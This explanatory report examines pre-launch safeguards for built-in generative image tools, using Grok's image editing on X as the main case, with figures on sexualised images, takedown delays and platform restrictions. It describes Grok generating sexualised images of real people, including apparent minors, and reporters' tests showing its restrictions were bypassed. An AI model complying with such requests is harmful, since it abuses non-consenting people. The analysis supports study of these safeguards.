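# Safeguards Before Launch for Generative AI Features on Online Platforms

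## What is a built-in generative feature, and what does misuse of one look like?

A built-in generative feature is a tool inside an online platform that produces images, video, audio or text at a user's request. Meta, which owns Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, introduced one in July 2026. *Introducing Muse Image* (Meta, 2026) gives ordinary examples of its use, such as erasing a stranger from the background of a photo. Users can send the result straight to a feed, story or chat. On the social network X, users can address xAI's chatbot Grok in a public thread, and Grok replies there, with a picture if they asked for one.

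Some users turn such tools against other people by making sexual images of classmates, impersonating a chief executive or fabricating statements by a politician. The dispute over what platforms owe the victims is largely about the period before launch. A feature launches when the platform opens it to users, whether to everyone at once or to a first group. Understanding the dispute requires knowing how a request becomes a picture and how platforms dealt with harmful posts before they had their own generators.

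### From a request to a picture

Suppose a woman uploads a beach photo and types a request to remove the man behind her. She controls only her text and her choice of photo. The platform decides whether the tool accepts only her own photos or also pictures of people who have nothing to do with her request. In July 2026, Meta briefly allowed pictures of other people. Axios reported in *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) that a user could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into an image. The account holder received no notice and had to opt out to prevent it. Meta withdrew the option on 10 July, three days after announcing it.

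The software combines the woman's words with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider gives a model before any user writes to it. A system prompt can set a tone, rule out subjects or tell a chatbot how to rephrase a request for the image model. The software may also do other preparation. Muse Image, for example, works with a second model, Muse Spark, to plan the layout and look up material on the web before it draws anything.

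The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the image tool in ChatGPT, describes checks before and after a picture is generated. A language model first compares the request with the company's policies and refuses it if it breaks them. A second model, which can interpret both pictures and text, then examines everything sent to the image generator, including the uploaded photo. Part of this analysis considers the text and photo together, because an instruction that is harmless for a picture of a shop dummy can be abusive for a picture of a colleague. The image model draws the picture only after these checks. What it can draw depends partly on its training data, which OpenAI filters to reduce explicit material. The second model then checks the finished picture, and the user sees it only if it passes. For its video tool Sora 2, OpenAI runs similar checks on video frames,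 audio transcripts and comments.

The beach photo passes all of this. The result may then appear in a private window, where the woman can save or post it. With Grok on X, the reply containing the picture is itself a public post. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) contrasts this with the older way of making a sexual fake. An abuser had to find a capable tool, obtain photos of the target, generate the image in private and then distribute it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and there was a gap between making the image and spreading it. A generator that replies in public threads combines these steps into one.

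Control over the stages depends on whose model the platform uses. Some platforms run their own model, while others buy access to one from a supplier. When a supplier is involved, the platform and supplier split control roughly as follows.

| Stage | Platform runs its own model | Platform buys access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Text and photo | User chooses; platform decides which photos the tool accepts | The same |
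| System prompt | Platform | Platform, within the supplier's rules |
| Checks on the request | Platform | Supplier; platform may adjust them and add its own |
| Model | Platform | Supplier |
| Checks on the output | Platform | Supplier; platform may adjust them and add its own |
| Place where the result appears | Platform | Platform |

OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for companies that build on its models, explains that OpenAI filters all prompts and all generated images, but customers can choose between standard filtering and a less restrictive setting. When the filter blocks something, the customer may learn whether the request or the output caused the block and which broad category it fell into, such as harassment or violence, but does not get the underlying scores. OpenAI handles the requests without knowing who made them. In *Build with child safety in mind*, it therefore asks customers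 to send a stable identifier for each user, which makes it possible to trace abuse to one account. It also holds customers responsible for their users' compliance with the law.

Real arrangements can be more complicated than the table suggests. Grok's first image generator ran on Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs (Fortune, 2024), so a single request on X involved a platform, a chatbot developer and a model supplier. xAI later replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora, which could also edit users' photos, according to heise online's *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok*. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* describes the roles of developer, deployer and user as often "blended and blurred". Even so, the first and last rows of the table stay with the platform in both columns, because a platform that buys its model still decides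 whose photos can be used and how widely the results can spread.

### How platforms handle what users upload

Platforms have much longer experience with user-uploaded content, which is material made outside the platform's own tools and then posted. In the oldest moderation method, a user reports a post, the report joins a queue, and someone decides whether the post breaks the rules. This process can fail, and Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints about such content led to fast removals.

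Software can detect some material before anyone reports it. Hash matching detects a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints. Perceptual hashing, which OpenAI recommends to its customers, still recognises a picture after someone has resized or compressed it. Child-protection organisations maintain lists of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that in many legal systems includes AI-generated images. Hash matching can screen a photo that a user uploads to an editing tool, but it will usually miss the new picture the tool generates because that picture is not yet on any list.

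To check unfamiliar material, platforms use a classifier, a model that sorts a request or an image into categories such as allowed and forbidden. The classifier described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) accepts text and images and returns an overall yes or no, along with a yes or no and a score for each category of harm. A platform that blocks content at a lower score misses fewer harmful items (false negatives) but blocks more harmless ones (false positives). OpenAI checks users' uploads with both methods, using hash matching to find known CSAM and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to find CSAM that may be new.

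Human reviewers decide the cases that software cannot settle, often in an order that a classifier suggests. If they confirm a violation, the platform removes the post and may suspend the account. It may also have to report CSAM to the authorities, depending on the country.

All of this starts after someone has made the content, and usually after someone has posted it. According to *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), sexual deepfakes of a well-known public figure spread across the major platforms so quickly in early 2024 that at least one platform temporarily restricted searches. By then the platform could only slow their spread. With a built-in feature, the platform can act earlier because the request passes through its own systems before any image exists.

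### What makes misuse foreseeable

Product-safety engineers used the idea of foreseeable misuse well before generative AI. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in the online technical dictionary Electropedia, defines it as use that the supplier did not intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a sensible manufacturer builds chairs that can bear it. The EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, has a similar definition and extends it to interaction with other systems. The Act measures misuse against an "intended purpose", which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This works less well for an image editor than for a chair if the editor's advertising invites people to describe whatever they want, because almost any picture then falls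 within the advertised use and only the provider's content rules identify the exceptions.

Foreseeable misuse of a built-in generative feature is harmful use that a careful provider could have predicted from the knowledge available before launch, even if the actual provider never considered it. According to a note in *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The argument over built-in generative features is mostly about the intentional kind.

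Accidental harm is different from deliberate misuse. If the woman with the beach photo got back a sexualised picture of herself, the tool would have erred on an innocent request, and there would be no abuser to deter. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) describes a real case in which a child protection worker gave a family court an AI-generated report with critical inaccuracies. The study classifies this as unintentional misuse, which is reasonable because the worker relied too much on the tool. But nobody meant to hurt anyone. A more accurate model or a human who checks the text could help prevent such errors, but would do little against a user who wants the harmful result.

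Another category is attacks that nobody could have predicted. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Potapov, who works for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation, describes a possible example. An abuser writes a manipulative script with one company's text tool, clones a trusted person's voice with another's, and makes false evidence with a third's image generator. Potapov argues that no single company could have anticipated the whole sequence. That may be true the first time, but once someone has described the pattern in public, the next provider can plan for it, so the category shrinks as more attacks are documented. A provider may also know the aim of an attack without knowing its method. It may be unable to guess which phrasing will get past its filter next month but still know that people will try to make sexual images of their acquaintances.

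Publicly reported incidents suggest that deliberate abuse of generative AI is common and that developers rarely fail to foresee how a tool might be used. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 such incidents and recorded the failures behind each. Malicious use was the most frequent, with 198 cases. False statements by the model accounted for 56, failed safety features for 13, and a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use for only 6. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the tool, like the man in the background of the photo. The small counts should be treated with some caution, because outsiders seldom learn what a developer expected before launch. Li and colleagues also warn that failed safeguards may be underreported, while deepfakes get disproportionate attention because they are sensational.

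### The main kinds of misuse

Sexual abuse imagery is the first type of misuse to consider because of the harm it does and how much researchers know about it. Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII) means AI-made sexualised depictions of a real person, produced or shared without that person's consent. When the person is a child, the image may also be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* describes a case, taken from a database of AI incidents, in which a male student at Lancaster Country Day School used generative AI to make nude images of more than 50 female classmates.

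Impersonation and fraud rely on a convincing voice or face. Several companies in Li and colleagues' collection lost money to criminals who used deepfakes to pose as their senior executives. The same technique can fabricate news, such as an appeal that a politician never made. *The Generative AI Paradox* describes automated calls before the New Hampshire primary that imitated a well-known politician's voice to discourage people from voting. Other fakes in Li and colleagues' collection spread false stories about voter groups and current events.

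Harassment and hateful imagery form a looser group. Li and colleagues found cases in which deepfakes defamed public figures and private individuals by making them appear to say offensive things. Providers expect such misuse. OpenAI gives developers the example of a blocked request for a poster that humiliates a coworker, and when it tests its image tool, it treats hate and abuse as categories of their own, alongside sexual and political content.

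Most of these examples did not come from a feature inside a social network. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind a fake nude, it ran on an open-source model, which anyone can download and modify. Such incidents are good evidence of what people want to do with generators, but weaker evidence of how they use those built into a social network.

Researchers have counted sexual imagery on a live platform, whereas the evidence for other kinds of misuse consists mainly of single incidents. This is why sexual imagery supplies most of the examples in the debate about built-in features. Fontana and colleagues examined 50,041 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok produced an image, some weeks after xAI launched image editing on X. They classed 1,526 of the conversations, or 3.05 percent, as NSII. The count is uncertain because a picture doesn't show whether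 the person in it consented. In 57 of the 1,526 conversations, the user claimed to be the person shown, which nobody can verify. Excluding those conversations lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

That debate comes down to three questions. The first is whether a platform should anticipate misuse before it launches a feature, or may wait and respond to the harm that appears. OpenAI tells its customers to consider misuse "from the earliest possible stage", but adds that its recommendations are not a universal standard of care. If platforms should anticipate misuse, the second question is which safeguards are reasonable before launch, given that every filter blocks some harmless content and misses some harmful content, and every restriction also affects legitimate users, such as people with beach photos. The third is whether a platform's responsibility changes when its own tool makes the picture.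 Potapov writes that generative platforms create content, whereas earlier platforms distributed it, so the platform becomes "part of the production process".

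## How does producing harmful content differ from hosting what users upload?

When a user uploads a sexual fake, the platform receives a finished picture, but when a user asks a built-in feature for one, the platform's software makes the picture from a request and perhaps a photo. In January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would be treated like people who uploaded it, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). This is a reasonable rule for punishing users, but it doesn't address the role of the platform, which does much more when it generates a picture than when it hosts one.

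### Four steps become one

The table compares the four steps that Fontana and colleagues identify in the older way of making NSII with what remains of those steps on X.

| Step | With separate tools | With Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| Get a tool | Find an app or website that undresses people in photos, or a model adapted for it | The tool is part of the platform |
| Get a photo | Find photos of the target and upload them to the tool | The photo is often on the platform already, or the user attaches it to the request |
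| Generate | Make the picture in private | Grok makes the picture in a public thread |
| Distribute | Post the picture on another channel | Grok's reply is already a post |

Some would-be abusers presumably gave up partway through the older process. The Star describes how little effort it took on X. A 23-year-old student had posted a photo of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. On New Year's Day 2026, she found that one stranger had asked Grok to cut the boyfriend out and sexualise her, and another had then asked it to go further.

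Built-in features can keep generating content separate from distributing it. In ChatGPT and Muse Image, for example, the user decides whether to share the result.

### What changes when the platform makes the picture

The most basic difference is that the platform's own model makes the content. The user still has the idea and the bad intention, but the model does the work that an abuser once did with other software. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, told The Star that Grok was not "acting as a passive publisher". That accurately describes what the software does, though courts may or may not agree.

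Generative AI features also lower the skill and cost needed to make harmful content. On Mr. Deepfakes, a large forum for sexual fakes that closed in 2025, some members paid others to make what they wanted. A request to Grok takes a sentence of ordinary language. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. In its latest assessment, X acknowledged that AI features can make synthetic intimate imagery cheaper to produce, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

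When harmful content is easy to produce, a few people can make a lot of it. The 1,526 NSII conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from 839 users. Most appeared only once, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. Someone with a private tool can produce pictures just as fast, but has to post each one separately.

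A generator that replies in public also supplies an audience. An ordinary upload may get hardly any attention. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, an audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted AI-made nudes of fictional women on X from new accounts that gathered about 34 followers each. The pictures averaged about eight views over three weeks. A reply from Grok, by contrast, can appear directly under the target's own post, where friends and colleagues are likely to read it, perhaps soon after it appears. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated that a typical tweet receives half its views within about 80 minutes, and that views peak 72 seconds after posting.

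Hash matching usually misses new pictures, and it can miss known ones too, because people can edit a listed picture until its fingerprint no longer matches and then upload it again. With a generator, they can get a new picture by repeating the request. But the platform could record which photo each generated picture started from, and then use a complaint about one picture to find every other picture made from the same photo. It has no such record for uploads made with unknown tools.

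The platform also knows more about a request than about an upload. X allows consensual adult nudity, and a moderator who looks at an uploaded nude often cannot tell whether the person in it agreed. A generator receives the original photo and the instruction, so the platform can see that the person was dressed and that the user asked to change this. The platform still cannot be sure that consent is missing, because some people edit photos of themselves, but it can refuse the request before an image exists instead of removing the image later. ChatGPT refused such a request in a test for the article in The Star, answering that it could not edit photos of real people into sexualised clothing.

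Seeing a user's request helps a platform prevent abuse only if the platform considers the whole request. Fontana and colleagues found that many abusive requests asked for small changes to clothing, pose or setting, any of which might be harmless in another context. Some users supplied two photos, one of the target and one of a costume. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend checking the whole conversation, including the photos and the finished picture, before publication.

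### A simple model

A rough calculation shows how these differences combine. For a generator:

Harmful posts = requests × share that are harmful × share not blocked × share published

For user-uploaded content:

Harmful posts seen = uploads × share that are harmful × share not removed in time

Suppose a feature receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 3 percent of them, or 30,000, are harmful. The number of harmful results that become public depends on how many the filters block and how many of the rest the platform or its users publish.

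| Share of harmful requests blocked | Every result published | One result in five published |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 posts a day | 6,000 posts a day |
| 90 percent | 3,000 | 600 |
| 99 percent | 300 | 60 |

Suppose the same platform also receives 1,000,000 uploaded images a day, of which 0.3 percent, or 3,000, are harmful. If moderators remove half of these before many people see them, 1,500 remain. To get down to 300, the platform would have to remove 90 percent in time.

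The platform has some control over every term in the generator formula. It influences the number of requests by deciding who may use the feature, how often and at what price. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that the number of images dropped significantly after X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January 2026. The harmful share depends mainly on users, but a platform can affect it by which photos it accepts and how it promotes the tool. Conger and colleagues trace the surge of interest in Grok's image editing to 31 December 2025, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The platform's filters determine the share blocked. The platform's design also determines the last term, the share of images made public, which was 100 percent for Grok on X because it replied in public.

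With uploads, the platform mostly controls the last term. It can scan pictures before they appear or restrict new accounts, but it cannot control what people make with other companies' software, and a general limit on uploads would affect every user.

The model is very simple and leaves out how its terms affect each other. A user whose request fails may rephrase it and try again, so stronger filters can increase both the number of requests and the harmful share. The model also counts posts rather than harm, so a picture that a victim's whole school sees counts the same as one that nobody opens.

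The third complication is that the two 3 percent figures measure different things. The figure in the example is a share of requests, whereas the figure of about 3 percent from Fontana and colleagues is a share of conversations in which Grok had already produced an image, so it leaves out everything Grok refused. If Grok refused nothing, about 3 percent of image requests were harmful. If it refused nine in ten harmful requests and no harmless ones, about 24 percent of all requests must have been harmful to leave 3 percent among the results. A researcher who sees only the published pictures cannot tell these situations apart, but the platform can, because it also has the refused requests.

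### How well removal works

The upload formula depends on removal "in time", and the evidence on that is discouraging. The audit by Li, Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of reporting the same pictures on X. The researchers generated pictures of five fictional women and used face recognition and reverse image search to check that none resembled a real person. They posted each picture ten times from ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. After 10 to 12 days, they reported half of the posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity. About a week later, they reported the other half as copyright infringement.

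X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. During three weeks of observation, it removed none of the 25 pictures in the nudity group and took no action against the accounts that had posted them. All 50 pictures were still online when the researchers reported them, so X's own detection had not caught them. In a preliminary test, X removed a picture after a complaint but left an identical copy online, even when the same account had posted both.

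The pictures were the same in both groups, so the reporting route is the obvious explanation for the difference. The two complaints did differ slightly, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short copyright notice. The posts also carried ordinary pornography hashtags, which might have made them look consensual to a moderator. But a platform that acts only on copyright complaints does not help most victims of NSII. The copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, and X gives the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the picture.

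US law has changed since the audit. The Take It Down Act, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), now requires platforms in the United States to remove a non-consensual intimate image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, whether the image is real or AI-made (FTC, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline of 19 May 2026 and found that all but one offered some way to report such images. X had added an option that named the Act. The review did not test whether the platforms then removed anything, and repeating the 2024 audit would be a good way to find out.

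Even a platform that always meets the 48-hour limit may act after most of a post's viewers have seen it. Pfeffer and colleagues found that about 95 percent of tweets received a negligible number of views after the first day. Their estimate covers tweets in general, and an image that people keep sharing may continue to get views for longer.

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, took sharing into account. They collected about half a million records of illegal content that Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat removed in 2024, and applied the removal delays to a simulated network of about 10,000 users. In the simulation, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw illegal content. Removal after more than a couple of weeks made almost no difference, and delays of that length were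 typical on most of the platforms. The study left out X because that platform's data contained suspicious patterns. It also covered everything from copyright violations to child abuse and assumed that illegal posts are as attractive to share as legal ones, so the results apply only roughly to NSII.

Victims describe the same delays in interviews. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 adults in the United States between April and August 2025 about their attempts to report intimate images of themselves. Of the ten who could say how long it took before they were able to stop reporting, three needed less than a day and seven needed months or years. One participant completed the same removal form four to six times because websites kept putting the photos back. Another said her photo had been on Tumblr for two weeks before the site acted,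 by which time others had downloaded and shared it many times. Several objected that platforms left reported images visible during review.

Thirteen interviews cannot establish how often reports fail. The researchers recruited partly through an advocacy organisation and sought people with long experience of reporting, which probably favoured difficult cases. Most of the cases also began before image generators became common. Still, Applied Social Media Lab (2026) reached a similar conclusion when it compared the reporting interfaces and policies of seven large platforms, describing the systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

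Qiwei Li, lead author on both the audit and the interview study, expects the 48-hour rule to help with only part of the problem. Li told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, that victims must still search for the images, document them, report them and start again when they reappear. In January 2026, the student whose bar photo Grok altered reported the pictures, as did her friends, and X never replied. There would have been no pictures to report if Grok had refused the two requests.

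### Would the same images appear anyway?

A platform might still argue that its generator adds little harm, because abusers can make the same pictures elsewhere and upload them. X comes close to this argument in its 2026 risk assessment. Scott and Jahangir note that the assessment mostly treats synthetic intimate imagery as a risk from content made outside the platform.

Other tools are easy to find. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) identified almost 35,000 models for making deepfakes of people, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 they examined closely, 96 percent targeted women, including Instagram users with small followings.

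Closing one source also does not necessarily reduce activity. Mr. Deepfakes shut down about a week after the passage of the Take It Down Act had become all but certain. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied how activity then changed on three other forums that have separate sections for sexual fakes and for other kinds of pornography. They estimated what would have happened without the shutdown and the law by using a synthetic control, a weighted combination of the unaffected sections that tracks the affected one before the event. Afterwards, people shared and requested more fakes than this estimate predicted, and some of the forums gained new contributors.

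This is good evidence about people who already visit forums for sexual fakes, since they know where to find tools and are willing to make an effort. It is weaker evidence about someone who sees a photo while scrolling X and types a request on impulse.

The figures from X suggest that many people make harmful images only when the platform itself offers a tool. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it. Outside tools were available throughout, so they cannot explain the increase. But these figures include harmless images, and some users may have switched from other tools, so it is unclear how many harmful images would not have been made without Grok.

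Estimating how many harmful posts a generator adds also requires knowing what share of harmful requesters would have made and uploaded the picture anyway. In the invented example, a feature that blocks nothing and publishes everything creates 30,000 harmful posts a day. If all of those users would otherwise have made the pictures with an outside tool and uploaded them, the feature adds no posts, although it may still bring the pictures a larger audience. If only one in ten would have, it adds 27,000 a day. Anyone who claims that a generator makes no difference is assuming that this share is close to 100 percent, which seems unlikely given how much extra work the older method takes.

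Researchers could estimate the share by comparing countries where a platform has opened a feature with countries where it has not yet done so, counting both uploaded and generated fakes in each group. They could also check whether uploads of NSII to X and other sites rose after X limited Grok in January 2026, which would be expected if users were merely switching tools. The method of Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro would suit either test. Counting the victims who had never been targeted before would also help, because a generator used mainly against new victims adds harm even if some of its users switched from other tools.

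Most of this requires data that platforms hold. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data access under the DSA in late 2025, and X declined. They collected public conversations instead, all from after the January restrictions, so they could not compare before and after. They also could not track how far the pictures spread.

### Where the two risks are alike

Once a generated picture is public, the platform has to find and remove it just as it would an upload, with the same delays described above. The generator formula would therefore be more complete if it ended with the same term as the upload formula, the share not removed in time. The harm to the person shown does not depend on which software made the picture, and in both cases the platform has to guess whether that person consented.

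Users can also upload one company's generated pictures to another company's platform. A network that receives a picture made on X, for example, gets an unfamiliar image without the request or the original photo. According to Conger and colleagues, the limits that X placed on Grok's public account in January 2026 did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Keeping results private reduces the number of harmful posts on the platform itself, but users can still share the pictures elsewhere. Indicator reports that many sexual fakes spread through private groups and disappearing messages. Victims cannot see these, so they cannot report them.

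## What happened when X launched Grok's image editing?

In late December 2025, X gave users a one-click button that used Grok to edit pictures posted on the platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge in use to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced the button. Conger and colleagues date it to 31 December, when Musk posted his bikini picture.

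Some users had been asking Grok to undress people before the button existed. In August 2025, xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence) introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's own website that allowed full nudity. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that requests on X to undress people became more frequent and escalated during December. On 28 December, Grok posted an apology for making sexualised images of two girls aged between about 12 and 16. The apology was itself generated text, so it does not show that anyone at xAI had looked into the case. But the post was public, and X did not restrict the feature for another twelve days.

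The first large measurement, *Grok Unleashed* (2026), covers the days around the launch. For the paper, Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and 20,000 images that Grok posted in the same period, without filtering either set by content. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. About 95 percent of the posts were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's post.

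A Google model labelled the images, and a manual check of 100 gave the same proportions. About half of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 percent of those images showed women. Bouchaud reports that 2 percent of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes 18-year-olds and children in ordinary clothes, so it is not the share of sexualised images of children. Bouchaud went through that 2 percent by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 percent of the sample. In most of the examples, teenagers had posted photos of themselves with a harmless request to Grok, and other users then asked Grok to sexualise them.

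### Two restrictions in one week

X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, so most users lost access. Fortune (2026) reports that Grok announced the change on Friday 9 January, although Conger and colleagues give the date as 8 January. Paying users are in theory easier to identify if they abuse the tool, because X has their card details. Experts, regulators and victims told Fortune that the restriction did not solve the problem.

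The limit also had gaps. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called it "pretty leaky", and Quartz reported that people who did not pay could still edit images on X. But the limit seems to have worked in Grok's public replies. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making the same number of images, the limit alone would have cut the total by 78 percent, though subscribers could still make the same kinds of images as before.

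Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the tool altogether between 10 and 12 January, and the Philippines then moved to do the same because of concerns about child safety. Quartz describes Indonesia's block as temporary. The published measurements of Grok's output do not separate users by country, so they cannot show how much abuse the blocks prevented.

On 14 January, with several regulators already investigating, X announced a second restriction. In a statement quoted by South West Londoner, X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to Holyrood, the restriction also applied to paying users.

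### How many images were there?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised. If that share holds for the total, Grok posted about 3.0 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute.

The broad definition covered any photorealistic image of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Images of sexual fluids also counted. The researchers did not look at the requests or the original photos, so their total includes images of people who did not exist or had agreed to the picture, and photos that were already sexualised before Grok edited them.

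The 65 percent figure comes from a sample of 20,000 images, so its 95 percent sampling range is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or 31,000 images. Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more. The Center reports the tool's accuracy as an F1 score of 95 percent, which combines the share of flagged images that truly were sexualised (precision) with the share of sexualised images that the tool caught (recall). Precision of 92 percent and recall of 98 percent would give this score and put the true share at about 61 percent. The reverse would give the same score but put the true share at about 69 percent.

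Chance matters more for the estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children, because it rests on only 101 images in the sample. Each sampled image stands for about 231 images on X. If the Center had drawn many samples of the same size, the count would have varied with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of 101, which is about 10. This gives:

95 percent range ≈ (101 ± 1.96 × √101) × 231 ≈ 18,800 to 27,900

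A fair estimate is therefore roughly 19,000 to 28,000. This range accounts for sampling error but not for errors in judging age. The researchers checked by hand that each person was clearly under 18, which removes most false positives. That check can't recover images the AI-assisted search missed or teenagers who might pass for adults, so the count is more likely to be too low than too high.

The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* used this estimate to claim that Grok made child sexual abuse material (CSAM) every 41 seconds. The rate is right, but the Center counted sexualised images of children, including images of children in swimwear, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM. Some of the images may meet a legal definition of CSAM, but the estimate does not count them separately. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images were still on X. Engadget's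 *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that images from removed posts could remain available through a direct link.

Conger and colleagues, writing in The New York Times, used a different method and reached a lower figure of 1.8 million sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model detected images containing women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the images were sexualised images of women, and applied that share to the 4.4 million images posted from 31 December to 8 January.

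The two results are compatible. If women appeared in 81 percent of the Center's sexualised images, as they did in Bouchaud's sample of minimal attire, sexualised images of women would make up about 53 percent of the Center's sample. The remaining 12-point gap could easily come from the Times's deliberately conservative count and the Center's inclusion of ordinary swimwear.

Other counts from the same weeks look very different because they measured narrower things. In a count for Bloomberg, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's feed for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "undressed" images an hour, or 112 a minute (Kumaresan, 2026, *Grok AI Is In The Spotlight Today*). Copyleaks, a detection company cited by Indicator, found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, and called this conservative.

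Even the low figures for Grok are large compared with those for earlier sites. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted far more sexualised images than that on an average day of the surge, though the numbers are not equivalent because a video takes more work than an edited photo.

### Did the restrictions hold?

AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January and found that fewer than 10 percent of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire, compared with about half around the launch. The same organisation counted the same kind of image both times, so this is the closest thing to a proper before-and-after comparison and good evidence that the share fell a lot.

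The cause of the fall is less certain. X announced its block on the evening of 14 January, after the fall had begun, but may have switched it on earlier. The limit to subscribers had also changed who was requesting images, and some people may have lost interest or become afraid of being identified. X could separate these explanations by publishing daily numbers of requests and refusals. The fall also cannot show how many images the same block would have prevented at launch, because there was no group of users who had the feature with the block from the start.

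Journalists soon found requests that the block did not cover. In *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* (2026), Peters reported for The Verge that Grok still readily edited photos of real people into sexualised poses. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X seems to have blocked requests for particular kinds of clothing rather than all sexualised edits of real people.

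X's limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reported that researchers and journalists could still make "undress"-style images and pornography there, although some users said they no longer could. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who might be minors. These conversations show what Grok could produce, but not what a typical private user asked for.

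After X announced the new limits, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with dozens of controlled prompts, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* mentions only "reporters", without giving a number. Grok still made sexualised images, even when the reporters told it that the people shown did not consent. Because the test used a few dozen deliberately chosen prompts, it shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

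### What Grok still produced in February and March

Fontana and colleagues measured ordinary use on a much larger scale. They set up ten accounts that, at random times each day, visited the page listing Grok's replies and saved the newest conversations, usually about twenty per visit. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they collected 2,039,067 conversations containing 5.9 million posts. Grok produced an image in 51,477 of these conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the images from 50,041.

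An open-source AI model, Qwen3.5, then used the text and pictures to flag 2,643 conversations in which the user appeared to have asked for NSII and Grok appeared to have complied. One annotator reviewed all of these by hand and confirmed the 1,526 cases mentioned earlier.

A single annotator manually reviewed what the model had flagged and rejected 42 percent of it, so the result depends heavily on one person's judgement. The team used only one annotator to limit how many people had to see disturbing material. In a separate test, three annotators labelled the same 200 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed, for example, about whether a picture was intimate and whether the person in it was real.

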